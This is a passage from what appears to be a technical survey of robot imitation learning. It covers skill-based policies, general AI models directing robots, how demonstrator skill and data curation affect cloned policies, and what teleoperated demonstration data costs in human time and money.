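On 12 simulated tasks with 100 scripted demonstrations each, a single AtomSkill policy succeeded in 74.2% of rollouts. The best alternative, a multi-task version of ACT without separate skills, reached 68.6%, and separate ACT policies averaged 46.9%. Every task's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 rollouts per task, so the gap between AtomSkill and multi-task ACT could be due to chance. Grouping the pieces made a much bigger difference within AtomSkill, whose success rate fell to 15.8% without either of the two training objectives that do this. Predicting the final pose added less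 than one percentage point.

On a real robot, AtomSkill averaged 90% on four one-armed tasks, compared with 70% for ACT. On three two-armed tasks it succeeded 60%, 10% and 20% of the time. These average 30%, although the paper gives 46.7%. The cutting rule also has an obvious weakness, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge: a continuous action such as spreading sauce may involve no change in the gripper. They tested only tasks with demonstrations, so, as with *RoboPRO*, the results don't show whether the policy can perform new sequences. (Section 9 covers learners that discover task hierarchies for themselves.)

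The runner-up in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge also used separate skills. He and his colleagues took the parts of the demonstrations that show picking, placing, opening or closing, pooled them across all 100 tasks, and trained a small set of added weights for each skill. A separate network predicts which skill the robot needs, and the software switches to the matching weights. A recording of someone picking up a toy in one task can then help the robot pick up a plate in another.

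Their single policy for all 100 tasks fully completed 21.3% of public test runs. Training separate added weights for 17 groups of tasks raised this to 26.9%. They then chose the best configuration for each task and added the four skills, which brought it to 38.1%. Since they made the last two changes together, the skills' own contribution isn't clear.

### A general model in charge of the steps

The high-level policy doesn't have to learn from demonstrations. In *Robo Harness*, Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026) use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general AI model with no robot training, as the high-level policy for the BEHAVIOR robot. Their system, RoboHarness, gives the model tools that turn its decisions into movements.

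1. The model marks points on the camera image, such as two points on a handle.
2. Software tracks these points and uses a depth camera to work out where they are in space.
3. The model states how the points should line up, for example that the fingertips should touch the handle.
4. A solver finds robot poses that meet this condition and rejects those the robot can't reach.
5. A motion planner works out a path, and the robot follows it.

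The model can also give small corrections directly, such as moving the gripper slightly to the left, without a cloned policy to perform the movements. It then observes the result and selects the next action.

The researchers still had to write a separate prompt for every task, setting out the steps and what the robot must not do, because the model often failed to account for the robot's body, and the robot knocked things over or got stuck. They don't report how long the prompts took to write. Writing a page of instructions probably takes much less time than recording 22 hours of demonstrations, but the human work still grows with the number of tasks.

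Qu and colleagues tested RoboHarness on the first 10 of the 50 tasks from 2025, with five runs per task. It averaged 44.5% with partial credit, compared with 34.8% for the best cloned policy in their comparison and 31.6% for the 2025 winner. It completed the whole task in 11 of the 50 runs. Scores by task ranged from 87% for picking up trash to 0% for canning meat. Because each task had only five runs and the prompts were written for these tasks, the results are early evidence that a general model can replace demonstrations, and they provide little evidence about the other 40 tasks.

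(He and colleagues describe another system called RoboHarness, in which a language model chooses between π0.5 and a motion planner. It succeeded in 43.3% of 60 runs on six tasks.)

Larger tests had similar results. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), an AI agent directed low-level skills learned only from the challenge's own demonstrations. It completed 37 of 100 runs on five tasks, while π0.5 working alone completed 7. The agent in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) fully completed 41.4% of 500 public runs on the 50 tasks from 2025. In their 2026 entry, Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra practise and then control the robot on 14 tasks. It scored 63.9% with partial credit, compared with 10.8% for their cloned policy, but they had chosen these tasks because the agent did better on them in earlier trials.

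Some agents need far less from the human demonstrator. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs for six of the 2025 tasks after seeing images from a successful demonstration, but no record of the demonstrator's actions. They practised for 128 episodes per task and averaged a score of 46.5%, counting partial credit.

He and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-6 Astra works from notes prepared from the demonstrations. It fully completed 37% of the 100 tasks from 2026, with one run of each, but it used a lot of computation. Preparing the notes and doing the run took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (word fragments) per task.

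## How much does the tutor's skill matter?

A recording can cause problems for a cloned policy in several ways, even when the tutor succeeds. Suppose the task is to pick up a cup. One tutor knocks it over, and another picks it up but takes a minute. A third also succeeds, but reaches from the left when everyone else reaches from the right. A fourth does excellent work by most standards, but picks up the cup so smoothly that the recording never shows what to do after a missed grasp.

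### Conflicting demonstrations

A policy that minimises squared error averages conflicting demonstrations (section 1), and the average can be worse than any of them. Suppose a robot has to drive around a box directly ahead, and half the tutors steer 30 degrees left while the other half steer 30 degrees right. If the policy gives one answer per situation, it minimises squared error by steering at 0 degrees, straight into the box. The loss is then 30² = 900 on every recording. Always steering left would avoid the box, but its loss is zero on half the recordings and 60² = 3,600 on the other half, which averages 1,800, twice the loss of driving into the box.

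A policy avoids this if it can represent several options. It might output a few candidate actions with a probability for each, then pick one at random. Diffusion policies can also produce different actions from different random starting points. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. Restricting the policy to a single answer cut its success rate on a two-armed task by 58% in relative terms.

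Even a policy that can represent two ways of doing a task may use only one. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) taught a real robot to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and one third lifted it. The trained diffusion policy only ever slid it. When the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, sliding stopped working and the policy failed every time, although lifting still worked.

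Tutors also differ in speed. If one moves a gripper along a line at 5 centimetres a second and another moves it along the same line at 10, one second of recorded actions from the same camera image ends in two different places. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, argue that differences in path are worth keeping because they show different strategies, while differences in speed mostly make the policy harder to learn. They trained a model to predict a suitable speed from the observation and resampled the recordings to match. On four real tasks, this raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. On two of them, wiping a table and making a sandwich, 60 resampled demonstrations worked better than 120 originals. Resampling doesn't suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

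### Experienced and inexperienced operators

Mandlekar and colleagues' robomimic dataset has become a standard source for measuring the effect of skill. For each of several simulated tasks, six people recorded 50 demonstrations each by remote control. The researchers labelled two operators Better (experienced), two Okay (adequate) and two Worse (inexperienced). In the Can task, the robot moves a drinks can from a large bin to a smaller one. In the Square task, it puts a square nut on a rod, which takes more precision.

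The table shows success rates for two kinds of cloned policy. One chooses each action from the current observation alone, and the other also has a memory of recent steps.

| Training data | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Square, no memory | Square, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Better | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 Okay | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 Worse | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
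| 100 Better and 100 Worse | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

On Square, adding the Worse demonstrations to the Better ones lowered the success rate of the policy without memory but raised that of the policy with memory, so whether clumsy demonstrations do harm depends partly on the learner. Memory also helped more when the data came from many people. On Square, it raised success from 52.7% to 78.0% with all six operators' demonstrations, but only from 78.7% to 84.0% with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator. One possible reason is that a policy with memory can detect which operator's approach it has started to follow and continue with it.

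### What is a demonstration worth?

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, turned this gap into an exchange rate. Their data multiple is the number of demonstrations that one group needs, divided by the number another group needs, for policies with the same success rate. They used robomimic's Better and Worse operators and trained policies with memory on between 10 and 100 demonstrations. For each group, they fitted a line

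ln(s/(1 − s)) = c + β ln N

where s is the success rate and N is the number of demonstrations. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope β is the same for both groups, and c is higher for the group with better demonstrations. Setting the two groups' odds equal gives the data multiple

k = N(Worse)/N(Better) = e^((c(Better) − c(Worse))/β)

Averaged over all 24 repeats on Square, k was 1.55 (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73), so about 62 Worse demonstrations are as effective as 40 Better ones. In one of the repeats, the exponent was 0.73, so k was about 2.07.

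That figure applies to robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds per rollout. Guo and colleagues let each rollout run for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, so they could apply different limits to the same policies.

| Time limit | Data multiple, Square | Data multiple, Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

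On Square, the Worse operators differed from the Better ones mainly in speed. Their demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long on average, and policies trained on them were slow too. With 100 Worse demonstrations, a policy succeeded in 35% of rollouts within 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds, compared with 55% and 57% with 100 Better demonstrations. On Can, a longer time limit closed much less of the gap in success rates.

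Clumsy tutors may also teach a robot how to recover from a lost grip. The two Better operators had to grasp the nut more than once in 2 of their 100 Square demonstrations, and the two Worse operators in 19 of theirs. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on Worse data regrasped in 27% of rollouts, and those trained on Better data in 9%. About half of the narrowing between 25 and 100 seconds came from rollouts in which the robot lost its grip or grasped again before succeeding, and the share was larger under other definitions of a lost grip. A team can also get such recoveries without clumsy tutors. *PGDG* (2026), for example, proposes generating them in simulation from a single demonstration.

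Mixed sets needed more demonstrations than the separate results for the two groups predict. If each demonstration were as useful in a mixed set as it is among others from its own group, each recording in a half-and-half set on Square would be worth an average of 0.5 + 0.5/1.55, or 0.82, Better demonstrations. The set would then need 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. It needed about 1.37 times as many, 13% more than predicted (with an interval from 6% to 21%). On Can, mixed sets needed 9% more than predicted. The excess on Square was almost the same at every time limit, so late finishes don't explain it. The extra weight that ordinary training gives to long recordings doesn't explain it either, because the excess remained when every demonstration had equal weight.

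With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the half-Better, half-Worse set even had a lower success rate than the all-Worse set, at 47% against 52%. Guo and colleagues note that this fits Shi and colleagues' explanation based on speed. But the effect of mixing varied with the operators. One pair of a Better and a Worse operator needed about 30% more demonstrations than predicted, and another pair needed about 15% fewer. On average, pooling demonstrations from the two Better operators also gave worse results than training on the same number from either one.

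### Is a less skilled tutor cheaper?

At the 25-second limit, replacing one Better demonstration on Square takes 1.55 Worse ones, each lasting 1.93 times as long. Recording them therefore takes 1.55 × 1.93, or about 3 times as long, so hiring the Worse operators saves money only if they earn less than a third as much per hour. If an experienced tutor earns $30 an hour, as in section 1's example, an inexperienced one has to earn less than about $10.

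The break-even wage is lower still, at 24% of the experienced tutor's, for a team that already has Better demonstrations and wants to add Worse ones. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones improved performance as much as adding 18.4 more Better ones, so it takes about 2.2 Worse demonstrations to match one Better one. With a 100-second limit, the break-even wages are 47% for replacing and 35% for adding. These figures cover only recording time, and would be lower if inexperienced tutors also needed more training or had to throw away more attempts.

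Weaker demonstrations may still be worth using if a team has already paid for them. In all four comparisons that Guo and colleagues made on Square, adding an equal number of Worse demonstrations to a Better set raised the success rate.

These exchange rates come from two simulated tasks with two operators in each group, and the policies received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images. Operators differed widely within the groups. Guo and colleagues also trained separate policies on 40 demonstrations from each of the six operators and compared them with the average Better operator. The two Worse operators had multiples of 2.53 and 1.41, and the two Okay operators had multiples of 1.20 and 1.58, so one Okay operator was less useful than one of the Worse operators. With different people, the break-even wage could easily be a half or a fifth.

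### Can a clone outperform its tutor?

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) starts from the principle that a cloned policy can only be as good as the demonstrations it copies. This follows from the training objective, because a policy with the lowest possible loss chooses each action exactly as often as the tutor did in the same situation, and so succeeds exactly as often. The bounds in section 2 all measure how far a policy can fall below the tutor's performance.

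Most of the policies described so far perform well below their tutors' level. Robomimic's operators succeeded in every demonstration in the Better set, but policies trained on 100 of those demonstrations completed Square only 57% of the time, even with a 100-second limit. For these policies, the shortage of data and the growth of copying errors matter more than the tutor's limits.

A clone can also outperform its tutor if the tutor's mistakes are random. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, and the tutor gets each one wrong 10% of the time. The tutor completes the task in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts, and so does a perfect copy. But a policy that always takes the tutor's most common action completes it every time. Bain and Sammut's autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they learned from, apparently for this reason. Cloning doesn't remove mistakes that tutors make consistently,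 as the slowness of the policies trained on Worse demonstrations shows.

One experiment by Mandlekar and colleagues is weak evidence that a cloned policy can outperform its demonstrations. From each of 100 starting positions in the Can task, an operator recorded one successful demonstration and one of throwing the can outside the bin. A perfect copy would succeed half the time, and the two kinds of cloned policy reached 64% and 70%. However, each figure is the best of about 40 checks during training, with 50 rollouts per check. If the checks were independent, a policy with a true success rate of 50% would be expected to reach about 65% on its best check.

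Other methods aim past the tutor deliberately. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, starts from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It learns a reward function R that gives higher totals to better demonstrations, using the formula

P(demonstration j is better than i) = e^(Rⱼ)/(e^(Rᵢ) + e^(Rⱼ))

If three recordings show a robot walking one, two and three metres in the same time, a reward for forward movement fits the ranking. Reinforcement learning can then look for a way to walk five metres, which no one demonstrated. D-REX, a follow-up from the same year, does without the human ranking. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier rollouts are worse. Both methods can fail if the learned reward is wrong outside the range of the demonstrations, and both need the robot to practise.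 (Section 11 covers improvement through practice.)

Speed is easier to improve. Guo and colleagues point to two methods from 2025, SAIL and DemoSpeedup, that train policies to work faster than their demonstrations. These could reduce the disadvantage of slow tutors, at least on tasks like Square.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

If some recordings do harm, software may be able to find and remove them. *TUCO* (2026) distinguishes methods that rate a recording by its own properties, such as smoothness, from those that rate it by how useful it is for a particular policy or task.

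Judging usefulness worked well in *RoboDrop*, by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026). For each of four real tasks, such as hanging up a cup and stacking cups, they collected 80 demonstrations from proficient operators and 20 from less skilled ones. The method needs a small set of demonstrations known to be good.

1. The software trains π0.5 on all the demonstrations once. For every recorded moment, it notes the direction in which that example would change the policy's weights.
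2. It finds the ten moments in the good set that look most similar and belong to a similar task, and works out the direction in which they would change the weights.
3. It scores how closely the two directions agree, and averages the scores over each demonstration.
4. It removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores and trains a fresh copy of π0.5 on the rest, together with the good set.

Without any filtering, the policies succeeded in 28 of 80 rollouts (35%). Removing the 20 lowest-scoring demonstrations per task, a fifth of the data, raised this to 51 of 80 (63.75%), and letting the software decide how many to remove raised it to 54 of 80 (67.5%). A simpler method, which compares each demonstration's situations and actions with the good set, reached 47 of 80, though the difference from 51 could be chance. In simulation, where the researchers had shifted the timing of a tenth of the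 recordings, removing a random tenth made no difference, while removing the recordings RoboDrop chose raised success from 84.0% to 91.6%.

Selecting demonstrations helped much less with robomimic's data. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of selection methods on 300 demonstrations per task from all six operators, and none did significantly better than keeping everything. On Square, a diffusion policy trained on the shortest half of the demonstrations succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full set. One method that favoured unusual movements kept 75 demonstrations, 51 from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled. Training on these gave a success rate of 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random 75.

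They also showed how easily a study can report a benefit that isn't there. Training on only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7% when they reported the best result from several checks of 50 rollouts. When they tested only the final version of each policy, with 200 rollouts, success was 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the shortest three quarters.

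Robomimic's demonstrations all succeed, so even the clumsy ones contain usable information, and a policy trained from scratch on 300 recordings may need all of it. RoboDrop's less skilled operators, by contrast, made mistakes in execution, and its policies had already learned from many other tasks, so losing 20 recordings probably hurt them less. Agia and colleagues' results depended on the task. Removing almost any demonstration made their policies for the Square task worse, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for lifting a cube. On a real knot-tying task, their selection method improved success by 38%. The method estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures in 25 to 100 test rollouts, so it adds to the work of checking.

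A score used to filter demonstrations can catch most of the defective ones and still miss the kind that ruins the policy. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* compared seven such scores on a simulated pick-and-place task with defective recordings mixed in. Filtering with the score that was best at telling defective demonstrations from clean ones produced a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, hardly better than the 3.3% achieved without filtering. The policy succeeded 90.0% of the time when the filter used one of the scores that were worst at telling them apart.

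### Do more tasks require better tutors?

Nguyen claims that the required quality of demonstrations rises with the number of tasks. A direct test would train policies on, say, 1, 10 and 100 tasks, using skilled tutors for some and unskilled tutors for others, and measure the data multiple each time. If the multiple on a given task rose from 1.5 to 3 as other tasks joined it, the claim would be right. None of the studies in this section ran such a test. Guo and colleagues trained each policy on a single task, and Shi and colleagues varied the range of tasks and the differences between tutors in separate experiments.

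The best-known indirect argument is that no tutor is good at everything. Suppose a tutor has an 80% chance of being competent at any one task. If the chances are independent, only 11% of tutors are competent at all of a given ten (0.8¹⁰). A laboratory with a long list of tasks then has to train its tutors, pay more for versatile ones or hire several. Hiring several needn't lower the quality of the data, because each tutor can demonstrate the tasks they do well, and different tutors' habits don't conflict within a task if only one person records it. (Section 9 covers learners that choose among tutors themselves.) The argument therefore supports the claim that more tasks raise the cost of finding and managing tutors more strongly than the claim that they raise the quality each task needs.

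Longer lists may also contain harder tasks, which may need more skill. Agia and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when a task is complex and demands precision. Robomimic's results are mixed. For policies with memory, the gap in success rates between Better and Worse operators was 27 percentage points on Square, the harder task, and 7 on Can, where success rates close to 100% left little room for a gap. The gap was larger on Can when measured in demonstrations.

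Pretraining on many tasks has not yet reliably made policies better at ignoring poor demonstrations. RoboDrop's π0.5 policies performed worse when a fifth of the data was poor, despite their pretraining. Agia and colleagues found that π0, an earlier model in the same family, also did better after fine-tuning on selected demonstrations.

Combining tasks creates new ways for a good recording to be bad training data. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) found that adding all the available extra demonstrations, or a random subset of them, to those of a target task can lower success on that task. A recording that does harm may be a flawless demonstration of a different task. As a collection covers more tasks, a reviewer is less able to judge from a recording alone whether it will help.

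As the number of tasks grows, recordings need to be labelled more accurately, which a more skilful operator wouldn't help with. If a policy learns only one task, every recording has the same instruction, so there is nothing to mix up. With 100 tasks, a recording of someone opening a drawer can carry the instruction for closing it. In a real-robot test in *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026), policies trained on data with some wrong instructions succeeded 73.8% of the time. Removing the recordings that software had flagged raised this to 78.8%, and correcting their instructions instead raised it to 90.0%. Correction keeps the recorded movements, which are still good examples of how to control the robot.

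## What do demonstrations cost in human time, patience and money?

A ten-second demonstration can take minutes of a tutor's time. *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story syndicated in the Miami Herald, describes Fernando Flores, who operates robots for Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells movement data to robot companies. He can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

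1. Using mechanical controllers, he makes a pair of robot arms pick up a coffee pot, pour some into a mug and put the pot back.
2. He checks for spills. If there are any, he deletes the recording.
3. He empties the mug back into the pot by hand.
4. He does it again, hundreds of times, sometimes after moving the mug or changing what else is on the counter.

Moving the mug is slower than leaving it where it is, but Lin and colleagues' results in section 3 suggest it's worth the time, because more recordings of the same scene soon stop helping. Someone also has to clean and label the recordings before a policy can learn from them.

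Very little of a collector's shift ends up as data. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), a newsletter analysis based on Chinese press reports and company documents, gives figures for AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker that runs a large collection facility. In June 2025 a reporter there watched a station laid out as a drinks shop, which recorded about 200 clips a day. Clips in AgiBot's published dataset average 10.7 seconds, so the station produced about 36 minutes of data a day. Collectors at another site, in Shandong province, work about 7.5 hours, and failed attempts don't count towards their daily quota. The drinks station's 36 minutes would be 8% of a shift that long.

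The average AgiBot robot produced much less data than that station. The facility collected about a million clips in nine months, or 3,700 a day. Across 100 robots, that is 37 clips each per day, less than seven minutes of data. The newsletter attributes the difference to rebuilding scenes, broken equipment, staffing gaps and stations sitting idle between tasks. Its calculation includes any days when the facility was closed and assumes 100 robots throughout, so the true figure for a working robot could be quite different. But Brohan and colleagues' 130,000 demonstrations, collected on 13 robots over 17 months, also average only about 19 per robot per day.

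Potter (2026) adds in *How to Train Your Robot* that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training, though he gives no number. He blames clumsy controls, which often don't let operators feel what the robot is touching.

### Fatigue and workload

Flores told the newspaper that the repetition can cause some discomfort, though it becomes second nature after a while. That is one person's account, whereas researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance.

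*From Canada to Japan* (2025) used it in a study of teleoperation over 10,000 kilometres. Overall workload was low and stayed about the same, but mental demand rose by about 15% in the second session. The researchers suggest that people might tire during long use. The increase is weak evidence of fatigue, because they tested each rating against several factors, and a single significant result (p = 0.037) could easily be due to chance.

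The choice of controls has a clearer effect. In *DexDirect* (2026), people guided the robot's arm by hand or used one of two remote-control systems. Guiding the arm had an average workload score of 2.01, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for the two remote-control systems. Most of the difference was in mental effort, since people guiding the arm didn't have to translate their movements into the robot's. Guiding takes more physical effort, which might matter more after 200 demonstrations than it did in the study.

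Awkward controls also take time. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compared hand guidance, a joystick and hand gestures. Wrapping a cable took an average of 61.4 seconds by joystick and 73.5 seconds by gesture. Joystick users had to split each movement into separate commands for moving and turning, and sometimes stopped to think about which button to press. Participants rated hand guidance lowest for mental demand, effort and frustration.

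*A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) found that no single device was best for every task. A 3D mouse gave better results and a lower workload than a virtual-reality controller for rotating an object, but the controller gave better results for pushing one, with no significant difference in overall workload. A laboratory with many tasks therefore has to buy several devices or accept that its operators will find some tasks awkward. The controller was more physically demanding in both tasks, and the researchers infer from the ratings that tired wrists were the cause.

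These studies are more useful for choosing controls than for planning an eight-hour shift. The most direct test of fatigue would compare the share of attempts that operators have to discard in the first and last hours of a shift. Sites that check every attempt, as the one in Shandong does, should already have much of this data.

Limited patience, which is on Nguyen's list, depends more on how many times people repeat a task than on how many tasks they demonstrate. Collectors in Shandong repeat one sequence of actions more than a thousand times. Someone who demonstrates 50 tasks 20 times each gives about as many demonstrations but may find the work less tedious, although they have to change the scene more often.

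### Questions from the robot

A robot can also try a tutor's patience by asking too many questions. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, compared a robot asking questions on every turn, only under certain conditions, and only when the tutor invited them. Cakmak and Thomaz later summarised the result in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, saying that people didn't enjoy a constant stream of questions.

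The most informative question for a robot to ask may not be the easiest for its teacher to answer. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki had 26 people teach a small humanoid robot called NAO. They compared a questioning strategy designed around the teacher's workload, a standard one in which the robot asks about whatever it is least certain of, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teachers felt they were doing.

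This matters for algorithms such as Nguyen's, which charge the learner a constant cost for each request. With a constant cost, ten questions in a row are no worse than ten spread over an afternoon. If each further question annoys the tutor more than the last, the learner will ask too many at once. (Section 9 covers how learners decide what to ask.)

### How many hours would 1,000 tasks take?

Kamil Dreczkowski and colleagues (section 10 covers their method) recorded 1,000 demonstrations in 17 hours, or about 61 seconds each. At that pace, recording 200 demonstrations for each of 1,000 tasks would take 3,400 hours, or 1.7 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Recording 8,000 per task, slightly fewer than Zhao and colleagues recorded for hanging up a shirt, would take that person 136,000 hours, or 68 years.

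These estimates are low because Dreczkowski and colleagues recorded only the part of each task in which the robot interacts with the object. The table compares their pace with that of other studies. In *COBALT* (2026), for example, 18 people controlled robots with smartphones and recorded 764 demonstrations in 6.77 hours of successful attempts.

| Pace | What the time includes | Time per demonstration | Hours at 200 per task | Hours at 8,000 per task |
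|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBALT | Successful attempts only | 32 seconds | 1,800 | 71,000 |
| Dreczkowski and colleagues | Interaction part only | 61 seconds | 3,400 | 136,000 |
| AgiBot's drinks station | A 7.5-hour shift | 2.25 minutes | 7,500 | 300,000 |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge | Recordings of long simulated chores | 6.6 minutes | 22,000 | 880,000 |
| AgiBot's average robot | A 7.5-hour shift | 12 minutes | 41,000 | 1.6 million |

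The tasks differ too much to rank the methods from the table. Even within COBALT, a demonstration took about 10 seconds for lifting an object and 78 seconds for moving something with two arms.

Preparation time depends on the number of tasks and hardly at all on the number of demonstrations. Suppose each new task takes four hours to find the objects, build the scene and teach the operator what to do. Preparing 1,000 tasks would then take 4,000 hours, more than the 3,400 hours of demonstrating. If a better learning method needed only 20 demonstrations per task instead of 200, demonstrating would take 340 hours, but preparation would still take 4,000. The formula in section 1 omits preparation time, and needs to include it if the tasks don't share a scene.

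### What would those hours cost?

Potter says expense is probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation, because it ties up both a robot and a person. AgiBot's facility has at least one collector per robot, and some tasks need a second person to reset the scene. Operators can work from countries with lower wages, and most of the remote operators at Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, do. But someone still has to be near the robot to pick up what it drops.

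According to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, Chinese collectors earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour, or about $3 to $4. Leju, another Chinese robot maker, sold its main humanoid for an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) in 2025. If such a robot lasts three years and works 2,000 hours a year, it costs about 51 yuan an hour, twice the operator's wage. An operator paid the $30 an hour used in earlier examples would cost about four times as much as the robot. The Shanghai company Matrix Robotics charges more for its MATRIX-3 humanoid, around $99,000 (Fortune, 2026).

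Processing may cost far more than either. An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The budget below uses Dreczkowski and colleagues' pace, the top Chinese wage and the middle of the expert's processing range, and assumes that every hour of work produces an hour of footage.

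| Item | Yuan per hour | 200 demonstrations per task | 8,000 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 26 | 88,000 yuan | 3.5 million yuan |
| Robots | 51 | 173,000 yuan | 6.9 million yuan |
| Processing | 600 | 2.0 million yuan | 82 million yuan |
| Total | 677 | 2.3 million yuan ($340,000) | 92 million yuan ($13.6 million) |

The processing figure is the least certain. It comes second-hand from one anonymous person and seems to refer to videos of people, where software has to locate the hands. A teleoperated robot records its own movements, so its data may need less processing. Without processing, the totals are about $39,000 and $1.5 million. Paying operators $30 an hour instead would add about $89,000 to the smaller budget and $3.6 million to the larger one.

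Idle time can raise these costs several times over. The newsletter divided wages and the price of the robot by the hours of usable data, leaving out processing, premises and quality checks. An hour of data costs 740 to 890 yuan at the pace of AgiBot's drinks station, and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan at the pace of the facility's average robot. Such data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so if the second estimate is right, the facility spends several times the market price to produce it. But that estimate depends on the same uncertain count of robots and working days. Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 an hour, about seven times the top Chinese price.

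### Collecting without a robot

Companies can save the cost of the robot by recording people directly. Viola Zhou, writing in Rest of World, describes a woman in Shandong who films herself doing chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan an hour. Collectors who use hand-held grippers, like the ones in Lin and colleagues' experiments, also earn around 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day, according to The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. (Section 8 covers what a robot can learn from such recordings.)

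Collectors can take home much less than the advertised rate. The journalist Yi Yuqin (易玉琴, 2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sold herself to robots"), reports that one Chinese platform pays a base rate of 20 yuan per hour of valid footage and rents out the recording device for 19 to 39 yuan a day. Someone who films for eight hours and has half the footage accepted would earn 80 yuan, or 41 to 61 after the rental, which is about 5 to 8 yuan per hour of filming. Daily bonuses can raise the rate to as much as 45 yuan per valid hour. The article also describes a garment factory that pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera while they sew, so recording takes almost no extra time.

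Yi also reports that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, less than the 600 yuan that ChinaTalk's expert says it costs to process. Some sellers may do little processing or do it more cheaply. The online retailer JD.com says it has cut processing costs by 60% and that 95% of its data is valid, according to Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots*. Those are the company's own figures, but a 60% cut would bring 600 yuan down to 240, within Yi's price range.

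Selling the same recordings to many buyers would spread the cost, as sharing a pretrained policy does. EconoTimes reports that such resale is often difficult, because buyers may specify the lighting, the background and particular movements, and may insist on exclusive rights.

JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of footage in two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. At 20 yuan an hour, the filming would cost 200 million yuan. Processing all of it would cost 5 to 7 billion yuan at the expert's rates, or 2 to 2.8 billion if that cost were cut by 60%.

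## What happens when the tutor's body differs from the robot's?

To turn a key, a person pinches it between thumb and forefinger and twists with the fingers and wrist. A two-fingered gripper can't roll a key between its fingers, so its wrist has to do all the turning. This is the correspondence problem from section 1. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn define it as finding actions the learner can perform that lead from a similar starting point through similar steps to a similar result, even though the learner's body may be very different from the tutor's.

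Brenna Argall and colleagues' 2009 survey of learning from demonstration divides the problem into two mappings. The record mapping goes from what the tutor did to what the sensors recorded. The embodiment mapping goes from the recording to what the learner can do.

Suppose a key must turn 90 degrees in a lock. The tutor, wearing a head camera, rolls the key 30 degrees with the fingers and turns it the other 60 with the wrist.

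1. In the record mapping, software estimates the hand's movement from the images. The thumb hides part of the key, and the software estimates that the wrist turned 55 degrees. The video doesn't measure how hard the tutor squeezed.
2. In the embodiment mapping, the gripper can turn its wrist and can open or close, but it has no counterpart to the rolling fingers. It turns 55 degrees and the door stays locked.

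With a perfect recording, the robot would still stop at 60 degrees.

### Copying the movement or the result

Nguyen describes two ways for a robot to imitate a tutor. Both are defined using a space of actions (everything the robot can do) and a space of outcomes (the changes it can cause). A forward model predicts the outcome of an action, and an inverse model finds an action that produces a desired outcome. In mimicry, the robot picks the action that best reproduces the tutor's movement, such as turning its wrist 60 degrees, whatever the outcome. In emulation, it takes the tutor's outcome as its goal, such as turning the key 90 degrees, and uses its inverse model to find its own action for achieving it.

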